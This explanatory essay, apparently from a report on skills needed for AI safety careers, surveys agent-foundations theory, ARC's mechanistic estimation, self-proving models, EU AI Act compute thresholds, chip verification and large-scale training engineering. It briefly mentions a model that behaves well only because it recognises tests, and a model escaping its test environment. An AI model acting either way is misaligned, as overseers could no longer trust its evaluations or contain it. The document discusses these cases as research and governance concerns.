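A natural first model of the agent is a formal system that proves statements. The agent would trust itself completely if, for every statement *S*, it could prove "if I can prove *S*, then *S* is true". But by Löb's theorem, which explained why two FairBots cooperate, such an agent would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

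This answers the precise question, but it doesn't show that self-trust is impossible. People trust their own reasoning while expecting to be wrong sometimes, so the definition may have demanded too much. A theorist could instead require an agent to give its own conclusions a high probability, and try to find out whether the same problem returns. MATS's *Richard Ngo* page lists a related project to extend results like the one about FairBots to probabilities.

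Proving the negative result takes mathematical skill, while seeing that the definition was too strict and proposing one closer to what people mean by trust takes philosophical skill. According to MATS's *Abram Demski* page, fit for his stream is roughly mathematical skill multiplied by philosophical skill. By that formula, an applicant who scored 5 out of 10 on both would be a better fit than one who scored 9 and 1, because the products are 25 and 9, even though the totals are the same. A good philosopher with almost no mathematics would probably struggle to write proofs or judge other people's, and a good mathematician with no philosophy might prove theorems about a definition that nobody has reason to care about. Demski says that either could still be an acceptable fit, so the formula is only a rule of thumb, and it reflects one mentor's judgement.

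He requires only that applicants can read and write proofs and have some fluency with probability and expected utility theory, in which a rational agent weighs each outcome's value by its probability. He also prefers people who know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Familiarity with logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, matters less to him.

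Ngo emphasizes philosophy more. He wants to develop intuitive concepts such as trust and identity until they can form the basis of new scientific paradigms, and the only qualification he has listed as required is very clear and curious thinking. However, MATS says in another description of his stream that the work mainly suits people with strong mathematical backgrounds.

### Estimating an average without sampling

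The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to know how often a model would do something catastrophic. Running the model on many random inputs and counting the catastrophes fails when they are very rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example in which an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. Someone who knew from the model's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million samples in all, and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that number directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

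ARC therefore works on mechanistic estimation, which means deducing a network's average output from its weights. The simplest case takes only calculus. A ReLU is a unit that passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise gives zero. Let the network's input be a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and let the unit's weights form a vector of length 1. The weighted sum *z* is then also a standard Gaussian, however long the list is, and the unit's average output is

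E[max(*z*, 0)] = ∫₀^∞ *z* · e^(−*z*²/2)/√(2π) d*z* = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

Someone could instead run 100 random inputs and average the outputs. The unit's output has variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341, so the standard error is √(0.341/100) ≈ 0.06. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 341,000 samples, whereas the deduction is exact.

The mean output of a network with one hidden layer of such units can also be calculated exactly, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, whether or not the units are related.

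This method fails when there is a second layer. Suppose a second-layer unit takes the difference between two first-layer outputs, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and applies another ReLU, giving max(*h*₁ − *h*₂, 0). Each first-layer output has a mean of 0.399, but the mean of the second-layer output also depends on how the two first-layer units' weights are related. If the weights are identical, the outputs cancel and the mean is 0. If they are opposite, *h*₁ − *h*₂ equals the first unit's *z*, and the mean is 0.399. If the weight vectors are at right angles, the outputs are independent and the mean is 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282.

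The theorist therefore has to track how the units vary together. One option is to compute the variance of *h*₁ − *h*₂ and treat the difference as if it were Gaussian. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation *s* has an average of *s*/√(2π) after a ReLU, which gives the last column of the table.

| Weights of the two first-layer units | True mean | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 |
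| At right angles | 0.282 | 0.329 |
| Opposite | 0.399 | 0.399 |

The estimate is exact in two cases and about 17 per cent too high in the other. Two independent units are both zero a quarter of the time, so their difference is exactly zero that often, while a Gaussian variable is almost never exactly zero. Adding hundreds of units brings the sum closer to a Gaussian, but some error remains and passes into the next layer.

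*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with means and covariances. Cumulants of third order and higher are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. But there are too many cumulants to track them all. A layer of 256 units has about 65,000 second-order cumulants and nearly 17 million third-order ones, counting every ordering separately.

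The hard part was working out which approximations were safe. The covariance between two different units typically shrinks as the network gets wider, but a unit's variance doesn't. An approximation that is harmless for covariances can therefore cause large errors in the variances, so the researchers treat the two separately. Without this change and one other, the error stops falling as the network gets wider. Someone who could only follow the algebra would probably have missed this, because it requires estimating the size of each term before calculating it.

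Wu and colleagues proved that, for random networks of any fixed depth, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width, provided the width and the target accuracy are high enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions but not ReLU, and it doesn't establish how wide the network must be, so they also ran tests. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of over 100. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

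These networks were untrained and had random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would follow a network through training, and the paper expects this to be much more difficult. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current algorithm would drop them.

### An explanation that gives away the answer

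To extend the method to trained networks, ARC needs to define what counts as an explanation of a network. Its first attempt required every network to have a short explanation that an algorithm could use to estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling does, in about the same time. But an "explanation" could meet this requirement by just stating the average.

ARC repaired the definition by splitting the input in two. The algorithm receives a random first part and has to estimate the average over the second. A short explanation can't list the answer for every possible first part, so it has to contain something more general about the network. ARC conjectures that such explanations always exist, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

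The principle also requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Loosely, the algorithm must never assume that cases it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose it starts with a rough argument that a network's average output is zero, then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. It should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give 1.

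Some of ARC's ideas are even vaguer. One is to detect when a model performs well on an input for the wrong reasons. An ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture.

For a London stream on this kind of work, MATS requires mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate at a leading university. It prefers fellows who can do productive research without formal problem statements, and lists basic machine-learning engineering as optional.

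### Proofs that a model can supply

Complexity theorists working on AI safety usually start with better definitions. In an interactive proof, for example, a verifier with limited computing power questions a more powerful prover and then accepts or rejects its claim. Completeness means an honest prover can get true claims accepted. Soundness means no prover, even a dishonest one, can get a false claim accepted except with a small probability. Theorists settled these definitions in the 1980s, so this safety work relies less on philosophical skill than Demski's does.

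In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to neural networks. A test score measures a model's average accuracy but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. They propose training the model to prove each answer to a verifier, and trained a small transformer to do this when computing greatest common divisors.

Suppose the model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. It can prove this by supplying the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The verifier checks the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers, without needing to trust the model or understand how it works. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model had output 3, it couldn't have found a matching equation, because adding or subtracting multiples of 84 and 30 always gives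 a multiple of 6.

Nobody knows how to write a verifier for a question like "is this advice safe?". Theorists hope scalable oversight will bring them closer, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores interactive proofs that are computationally efficient for both the prover and the verifier.

This work requires complexity theory and some machine learning. *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT (Paradise, 2026), covers two ways to train such a model, using either transcripts of proofs or feedback from the verifier. MIT's *Research Scientist 3* advert is for someone to lead a research programme on these models, in a team that spans theoretical computer science, machine learning and formal verification.

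An older stream, MATS's *Provably safe AI*, combined proof with interpretability. Fellows worked out how a small trained network computed its answers, then wrote programs to bound how far the network could deviate from that explanation. They needed the usual interpretability skills and had to enjoy at least one area such as complexity theory, number theory or working through inequalities.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims for a general mathematical theory of agents and how they learn. One of its tools is the credal set, a set of probability distributions used when an agent doesn't know which one is right. For example, an agent that puts the chance of rain between 20 and 60 per cent might choose whatever does best in the worst case. Kosoy has asked more of newcomers than the MATS streams do. For a mentoring programme that didn't go ahead that year for lack of funding, she required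 experience of proving original, non-trivial theorems and planned to give applicants a test of several problems. She expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs, though she required no formal credentials. A typical project was to take an existing idea in the agenda and write a more rigorous account of it.

### How can anyone tell who is good at this?

Theorists get feedback more slowly than empirical researchers, and may spend a year on one definition. MATS expects many Theory fellows to keep refining their results after the programme ends. This slow pace makes it hard for employers to judge applicants by their results, so they read what applicants have written or set them problems to solve.

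Proofs are the easiest part to judge because another mathematician can check each step, but the gap in Critch's 2019 theorem still lasted until 2026. A correct proof doesn't show that the definition was worth using. To test the definition, theorists depend on colleagues who look for absurd ways to satisfy it, such as an explanation that just states the answer. Few people in a small field can do this, and they may share blind spots.

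ARC had a similar problem judging its own progress, because it had worked on mechanistic estimates for years without a benchmark for when a method was good enough. It then made beating sampling the benchmark. ARC had introduced the basic cumulant method in 2022, but found the details that made it competitive only after adopting this goal. It has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks, so outsiders can show their ability with a score.

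ARC has no such measure for the next step, which is to describe the structure that training adds to a network. The ARC researcher who discussed detecting wrong reasons admits that his colleagues don't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. He thinks good toy examples would be a big advance and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Could experiments settle these questions?

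Demski argues that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for it, and that such arguments are harder to make about intelligent agents because they can deliberately break patterns that looked reliable. A model that behaves well in 10,000 tests may do so because it recognises tests, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

Theory can also show the limits of an approach. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If someone could do this to a model's weights, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record structure as it forms. Experiments on ordinary models would not have revealed this problem, because those models aren't scrambled.

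The main objection to doing theory without experiments is that the results may not describe real systems. For example, a theorem about an ideal reasoner may never apply to a trained network. This worry helps explain why demand for theorists fell before partly recovering, and why some theorists moved to working on language models. A participant in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* answers that few people have spent much time looking for a good formalism, and that there is little evidence that none exists. That is a reason to keep looking, but it does not show how long the search might take.

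I find the objection more convincing against untested theory than against theory in general. Wu and colleagues used error analysis to design their algorithm and experiments to find where it stopped working. In the proof-systems stream at MATS, researchers test their intuitions on frontier models and on tiny "fruit-fly" models, and often publish a theorem alongside an experiment. Agent foundations has fewer such checks because nobody can yet build the reasoners it studies.

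*Returning to ARC*, by the executive director who returned to the post in 2026, makes a limited case for theory. It puts the chance that existing safety methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent, and the director wants an alternative ready in case they do. ARC is betting that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director thinks very likely, and that explanations aren't much harder to find than the phenomena, which the director gives less than even odds. The director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time and, if the approach is going to fail, sees a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months. The director also concedes that most alignment work should go into building scientific understanding, and that one of the main arguments against joining ARC is that researchers could still push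 existing methods much further.

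## What does technical governance require?

People in technical governance often have to apply a definition that is already law, whereas theorists can spend a year looking for the right one. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Applying this rule requires someone who can estimate the number of operations in a real training run and someone who knows what the EU may do if a company's estimate is wrong.

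*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) distinguishes technical governance from safety research because technical governance doesn't aim to make AI systems safer directly. A governance researcher might show officials where they need a rule, help them compare possible rules, or build the means of enforcing one.

### What the work consists of

Verifying a claim about chips might mean checking that a company keeps them in the country it says it does. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal had to go both ways. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up. The method fails if someone can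 copy the key out of the chip, since a machine near the server could then answer for a chip on another continent. Designing such a check takes knowledge of cryptography and hardware, the two backgrounds that Reuel and colleagues match to this problem.

Audit designers decide what the auditor may see and leave most of the test-building to evaluators. Reuel and colleagues note that broad access can conflict with security. An auditor who can only send prompts may miss faults that show up in a model's weights, but a developer who hands over the weights risks their theft. A designer might let auditors run their own code on the developer's machines without copying anything, and would then have to work out whether that code could leak the weights.

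Someone drafting a standard has to turn a general duty into steps that a company can take and an inspector can check. For example, developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the authorities (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The drafter has to specify whether a model's escape from its test environment counts as serious if it harms nobody. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025, to help developers show that they meet such duties.

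Researchers can also test whether a rule is enforceable before anyone adopts it. Many policymakers favor watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated content for software to detect. Reuel and colleagues doubt that current methods are good enough for what policymakers want. A researcher could paraphrase watermarked text and crop watermarked images, then measure how often the detector still finds the watermark and how often it wrongly flags human work.

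Reuel and colleagues match their open problems to seven technical backgrounds. They list five for the problem of verifying what a set of chips is computing: machine-learning theory, cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware engineering and software engineering. They match applied machine learning, the usual background in empirical safety research, to many problems in assessment and monitoring but to none in verification. Someone with only the shared empirical skills would therefore probably find verification the hardest part of the field to enter.

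### Is the model above the threshold?

In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) gives an approximation for some large language models that use every parameter on every token:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and in about twice as many operations when the developer's software works out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs

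6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

operations, which is above the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens the figure is 9 × 10²⁴, which is below it. The model would cross the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

Deciding which operations to count is harder. The Commission includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data, even for text the developer discarded, unless the data are publicly accessible. Suppose 1 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens are synthetic, and the developer selected them from 10 trillion generated by another model of the same size. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, because the parameters aren't updated, so the 10 trillion tokens add 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

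| Training run (100 billion parameters) | Operations to count | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 15 trillion tokens, none synthetic | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 15 trillion tokens, some of them private synthetic text | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| The same run, if the synthetic text is public | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |

Read literally, the exemption would let a developer get below the threshold by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission included it because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text.

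The Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. An estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ is consistent with anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, and an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁵ with anything from 8.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.56 × 10²⁵. Both ranges include the threshold. Developers must document their assumptions, so an official who doubts a figure can examine them.

Developers may instead work from their hardware, with the formula

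*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the number of seconds they ran, *H* the peak speed of each chip and *U* the average share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes that *U* is 50 per cent. On those figures, 10,000 chips would complete the larger run in about 28 days. Now suppose an inspector learns from the owner of the data centre that a company used 10,000 H100s for 28 days. If the chips achieved 50 per cent of their peak speed, the run was above the threshold. If they achieved 35 per cent, it came to about 8.4 × 10²⁴ and was below. The inspector can't tell which without the company's logs or some way to measure utilisation from outside.

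*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission's research service, examines both methods. It also covers the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

A company has to know when to report its figure as well as how to calculate it. Recital 112 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) gives a developer two weeks to notify the EU after it meets the threshold or learns that it will. Training on this scale takes planning, so a developer that has reserved 10,000 chips for the larger run may have to do so before the run begins.

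It also has to know whether it is the responsible party. If a second company modifies the 1.2 × 10²⁵ model, that company becomes the provider of a new model if its own training used more than a third of the original compute, which is 4 × 10²⁴ operations. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that can't be expected to know the original figure should use a third of the threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that used 3.5 × 10²⁴ would meet the test for becoming a provider if it couldn't be expected to know the original figure, but not if it knew it.

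The EU's classification of the model also depends on more than the total. A developer above the threshold can contest the presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. Under the European Commission's text of Article 51, the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's copy of Annex 13 include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data, so the 15-trillion-token model could still be classed as a systemic risk.

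The threshold is in dispute. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission hadn't committed to changing it. Article 51 still gave the figure as 10²⁵ in July 2026. A technical analyst can estimate how many models each possible threshold would catch and how well compute predicts what they can do, but how many companies the EU should burden is a political choice.

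Mistakes now have consequences, because since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, but had not named the companies or accused them of a breach, according to Arab 48.

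### Engineers, researchers and officials

An engineer who builds verification tools can specialise in one subject, such as chip security, and know little about legislatures. The main test is whether a determined cheat can beat the tool. The engineer still has to think about who will use the tool. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware that lets inspectors monitor AI developers could also let a government spy on legitimate users.

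Designing proposals requires less specialist knowledge, and MATS fellows can evidently start on one before they know enough to build the hardware. For Mauricio Baker's stream on verifying the use of AI compute, MATS asks for strong analysis and writing, pragmatism, initiative, quick learning and knowledge of the AI landscape. An earlier listing for his stream, which also offered technical projects on verifying AI treaties, had no hard requirements.

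A researcher who turns technical facts into policy options needs more breadth. Distillation, for example, means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The European Commission lets developers leave out the compute they used to train the larger model, so a company could distil a model far above the threshold into one below it. The researcher would first find out how much of the larger model's ability the small one keeps. If it keeps a lot, officials could count part of the larger model's compute or add a capability test. They could also keep the rule and designate such models individually, but they would have to identify each one.

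Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard Kennedy School, offers MATS fellows technical governance projects, including auditing laws for technical ambiguities and loopholes. According to MATS's *Stephen Casper* page, he looks for people who pursue projects on their own initiative and have experience with most stages of research, from ideas to publication. He thinks almost all AI research has little practical value, and that the most important skill is designing a project around a specific plan for impact. An audit that finds a real loophole might still achieve nothing if officials receive it after they have finished revising the law.

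The official has to make a rule work in individual cases, usually as part of a team. In July 2026 the Commission invited applications for about 40 enforcement posts at its AI Office during 2027, subject to budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists four roles:

| Role | Typical work | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist | Evaluating models and investigating possible breaches | One or more of ten technical profiles, from AI safety to chips and forecasting |
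| Legal officer | Investigating breaches and helping to write guidelines | A law degree, two or three years' relevant practice, and knowledge of the legal problems AI raises |
| Operations specialist | Tracking exchanges with companies and flagging missed deadlines | Coordination, project management or process design |
| Paralegal | Managing case files and preparing evidence | A relevant diploma and two years' experience |

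If a company reported 9 × 10²⁴ operations, a technology specialist might ask how it had treated synthetic data, and a legal officer might work out whether the office could compel an answer. The Commission asks technology specialists to explain complex technical ideas in clear language, but treats experience of regulation, audit or law as an asset rather than a requirement.

It also sets conditions unrelated to technology or law. Applicants must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another, and the initial contract is for one year. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, wanted a data scientist to help supervise the AI systems that EU bodies use, but considered only existing EU officials and people who had passed the recruitment competition for administrators.

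Such conditions shrink the pool of candidates. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that recent adverts offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 and that hiring was so slow that some candidates took other jobs. The UK's AI Security Institute could pay more than usual for the civil service and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. About 90 of its 250 staff were technical, and it had no equivalent law to enforce, so it could concentrate on studying models. At the AI Office, 40 of 140 staff worked on safety in 2026 (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Critics were still complaining that October about the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

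### What do technically strong candidates lack?

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 thought governance candidates mainly lacked knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which US agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, what regulatory mechanisms are available or how officials make policy.

The dispute over the EU threshold shows why this knowledge is useful. A researcher who wants a higher threshold needs to know that the Commission can change it through a delegated act, without a new law. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules. A proposal written for the simplification package, however good, would have gone to the wrong place.

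The text of the law contains the procedure for a delegated act but did not include the Commission's preference. MATS's interviewees said that much of what matters, such as political timing and how to get something through a bureaucracy, is tacit knowledge that people learn through mentoring and internships in government. They also believed that social skills often separate successful candidates from equally analytical ones who struggle. Policy staff have to build relationships with people who disagree with them, accept partial wins and keep going when the process is frustrating. Much of the job is explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings, memos and briefs.

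MATS therefore recommends placing fellows in congressional offices, think tanks or government agencies, which it considers far more valuable than policy projects done in isolation. The recommendation is plausible but rests on a few governance interviews. The examples also come mainly from the United States, and employers may favour government experience partly because it brings contacts.

For its *Policy and Governance* track, MATS looks for people who can reason and write clearly about how institutions should govern advanced AI. Past fellows have come from fields including economics, law, security studies, computer science, history and journalism. Fellows write policy memos, comments on proposed regulations, technical specifications and research papers for readers such as regulators, standards bodies and the governance teams of AI companies. The track's selection rubric covers research skill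 and analytical communication, while the empirical track's rubric has technical execution in place of analytical communication (see *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?*).

Individual mentors add their own requirements. MATS's *McKenna Fitzgerald* page lists a general understanding of the US political system, including how Congress legislates. A stream on coordination between China and the West wanted fellows who understood Chinese AI governance, the main risks from frontier models and US–China relations. Another, on how the US government could insure against AI disasters without subsidising AI companies, encouraged applications from experts in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to produce a desired outcome.

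### How deep must the technical skill go?

Organisations differ on whether applicants need a technical background. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative accepts people from policy, law or political science into its technical research programme only if they have a clear technical background. MATS does not require one across its whole governance track, which includes institutional analysis as well as technical work.

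How much technical knowledge a person needs depends largely on which mistakes they have to catch without help. A lawyer could learn to multiply 6 × *P* × *D* in a few minutes, but many recent models are sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters on each token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Someone who used the total parameter count in the formula would get 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, about ten times too many. Avoiding this error requires a working knowledge of how such models run, though not the ability to train one. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who previously worked at DeepMind, similarly told Transformer that the people who set compute thresholds need to understand model training and deployment in detail.

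Work on verification tools requires much deeper knowledge, because a single flaw can defeat the whole scheme. For example, an attacker who extracted one key could defeat the check on a chip's location. A policy researcher can describe the scheme and compare it with alternatives, but needs a hardware specialist to judge whether the key is safe from extraction.

Enforcement officials need enough technical knowledge to argue with the companies they supervise. If nobody in the office can redo a compute estimate, the office has to accept the company's figure. A large regulator can divide the work between engineers and lawyers and consult outside experts, as the European Commission does with a scientific panel of 60. A small think tank or a legislator's office may have only one person working on AI. That person will probably do better with moderate technical knowledge and a good understanding of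 government than with great depth in either, but needs to recognise when a question requires a specialist and know which one to ask.

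## When is frontier-scale engineering needed, and when do small models suffice?

Empirical researchers also have to recognise when a project needs a specialist, which often depends on the size of the model. One person could run the first version of the agreeableness experiment on a single rented processor. Frontier-scale work, meaning models or training runs as large as those at the leading companies, needs engineers who can keep hundreds or thousands of processors working together, and memory is usually the first obstacle.

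### Sixteen bytes per parameter

A model that is only answering prompts takes up about 2 bytes of memory per parameter at the usual 16-bit precision. Training takes much more. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out the figure for Adam, a very common algorithm for adjusting parameters. For each parameter, the processors have to store

- the parameter itself (2 bytes)
- its gradient, which measures how a small change in the parameter would affect the model's error (2 bytes)
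- a more precise copy of the parameter, because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to record small adjustments (4 bytes)
- running averages of the gradient and of its square, which Adam uses to set the size of each adjustment (4 bytes each).

That makes 16 bytes, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that figure. The table applies it to four model sizes.

| Parameters | Memory to run the model | Memory to fine-tune all of it | Fewest 80 GB processors for fine-tuning |
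|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 24 GB | 1 |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 128 GB | 2 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 16,000 GB | 200 |

These are minimums, because training also has to store activations, and the 70-billion-parameter model would already fill 14 processors exactly. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 60 GB for activations when it trains on 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens at once. Engineers can reduce this to about 8 GB by discarding most activations and recomputing them when needed, which adds about a third to the computation.

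### Training a small addition instead

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost by leaving the original parameters as they are. For each weight matrix *W*, the researcher trains two much thinner matrices, *A* and *B*, and the model then uses

*W*′ = *W* + *γBA*

where *γ* is a constant. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If the researcher chooses a rank of 16, *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W* but can write to at most 16 independent directions, which limits how much the training can change.

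Only the matrices *A* and *B* need gradients and Adam's running averages. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a rank of 256 throughout an 8-billion-parameter model adds 0.7 billion parameters. At 16 bytes each, these take about 11 GB, and the frozen model takes another 16 GB. The total is 27 GB, compared with 128 GB for training every parameter, so it fits on one processor with plenty of room for activations.

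Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning with LoRA, so it benefits if the method looks good, but its experiments were fairly thorough. It tried ranks from 1 to 512 on two families of open-weight models, and searched for the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each. LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but learned less efficiently when a dataset contained more than the added matrices could hold. In reinforcement learning, even a rank of 1 matched full fine-tuning. In one of these experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. If each attempt yields one bit of information, right or wrong, the run supplies about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 matrices have about 3 million parameters to store them in.

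Thinking Machines warns that LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times larger than full fine-tuning, and that people often forget to change it. LoRA also works worse when applied only to the attention heads. Someone who makes either mistake may blame LoRA or, worse, conclude that the behaviour they were trying to train is hard to learn.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. Two models can therefore get the same score after different internal changes, so an interpretability study of how LoRA changed a model may not apply to a model that a company fine-tuned in full.

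### When one machine isn't enough

To fine-tune all 70 billion parameters, engineers have to split the model across machines. The easiest way to use many processors is to give each a full copy of the model and a different batch of examples, then average the gradients. This speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each processor needs. Rajbhandari and colleagues instead divided that memory, 16 bytes per parameter, among the processors, so that with 64 of them each stores 17.5 GB.

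The price is more traffic between processors. Each one has to fetch the parameters it lacks twice per training step, once to compute the model's output and once to compute the gradients, and then share the gradients. Each exchange involves 140 GB of data, of which a processor already holds one part in 64, so at every step it sends about

3 × (63/64) × 140 GB ≈ 413 GB

This takes about 8 seconds over a connection that carries 50 GB a second. Engineers try to run the transfers while the processors are computing, so that little of that time is wasted.

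Engineers can also split each layer between processors or put different layers on different processors. Splitting layers requires the processors to exchange results at every layer, which works well inside one machine but badly over the slower connections between machines. When Rajbhandari and colleagues tried this with a 40-billion-parameter model on two machines, the processors ran at less than 5 per cent of their peak speed. Hardware has improved since 2019, but engineers still have to match the split to the speed of each connection and diagnose odd failures. Some training runs in that study ran out of memory with over 30 per cent of it free, because the free space was in pieces too small to use.

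Hardware faults become routine as well. Suppose each processor fails once every five years on average. A run on 14 processors will lose one about every 130 days, while a run on 1,000 will lose one about every 44 hours. One failure can stop the whole run, because the others are waiting for its results. Engineers therefore save the state of the training regularly. If a save takes *C* minutes, failures come every *M* minutes on average and the engineers save every *T* minutes, the share of time they waste is roughly

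*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The second term is there because a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. The waste is smallest when *T* = √(2*CM*). If each save takes 5 minutes and the run uses 1,000 processors, the best interval is about 2 hours 40 minutes, and about 6 per cent of the time is wasted. Without saves, a month-long run would almost certainly never finish.

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them, so writing speed often limits how fast training can go. If each of the 320,000 attempts in the maths experiment were 2,000 tokens long, writing them would take 74 days at 100 tokens a second, but 9 hours at 20,000 tokens a second. To reach such speeds, engineers generate text with an inference server, which is software built to run models fast, and update the parameters with separate training software. The two programs can give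 slightly different probabilities for the same token. Thinking Machines corrected for this by weighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.50 in one program and 0.55 in the other gets a weight of 1.1. Without the correction, the code runs with no error message but trains the model on a slightly wrong objective.

Few people write all this software alone. At large companies, many teams share a codebase, and a careless change can break a colleague's experiment. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 said candidates need to be able to navigate a large production codebase, learn existing infrastructure quickly, coordinate across teams, and judge how long a piece of code has to last. A fellow who spends three months working in their own notebook gets little practice at any of this. Some employers suggested giving fellows access to shared clusters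 and large codebases, where they could submit changes for others to review.

### Safety research and production at frontier companies

According to the same interviews, frontier companies treat safety research and production implementation as separate roles. Researchers try out new ideas, and implementers build the successful ones into products. An implementer who reduces harmful answers must avoid making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS reports that people can't study this work outside the companies and that it takes senior software engineering skills, usually gained over years in industry.

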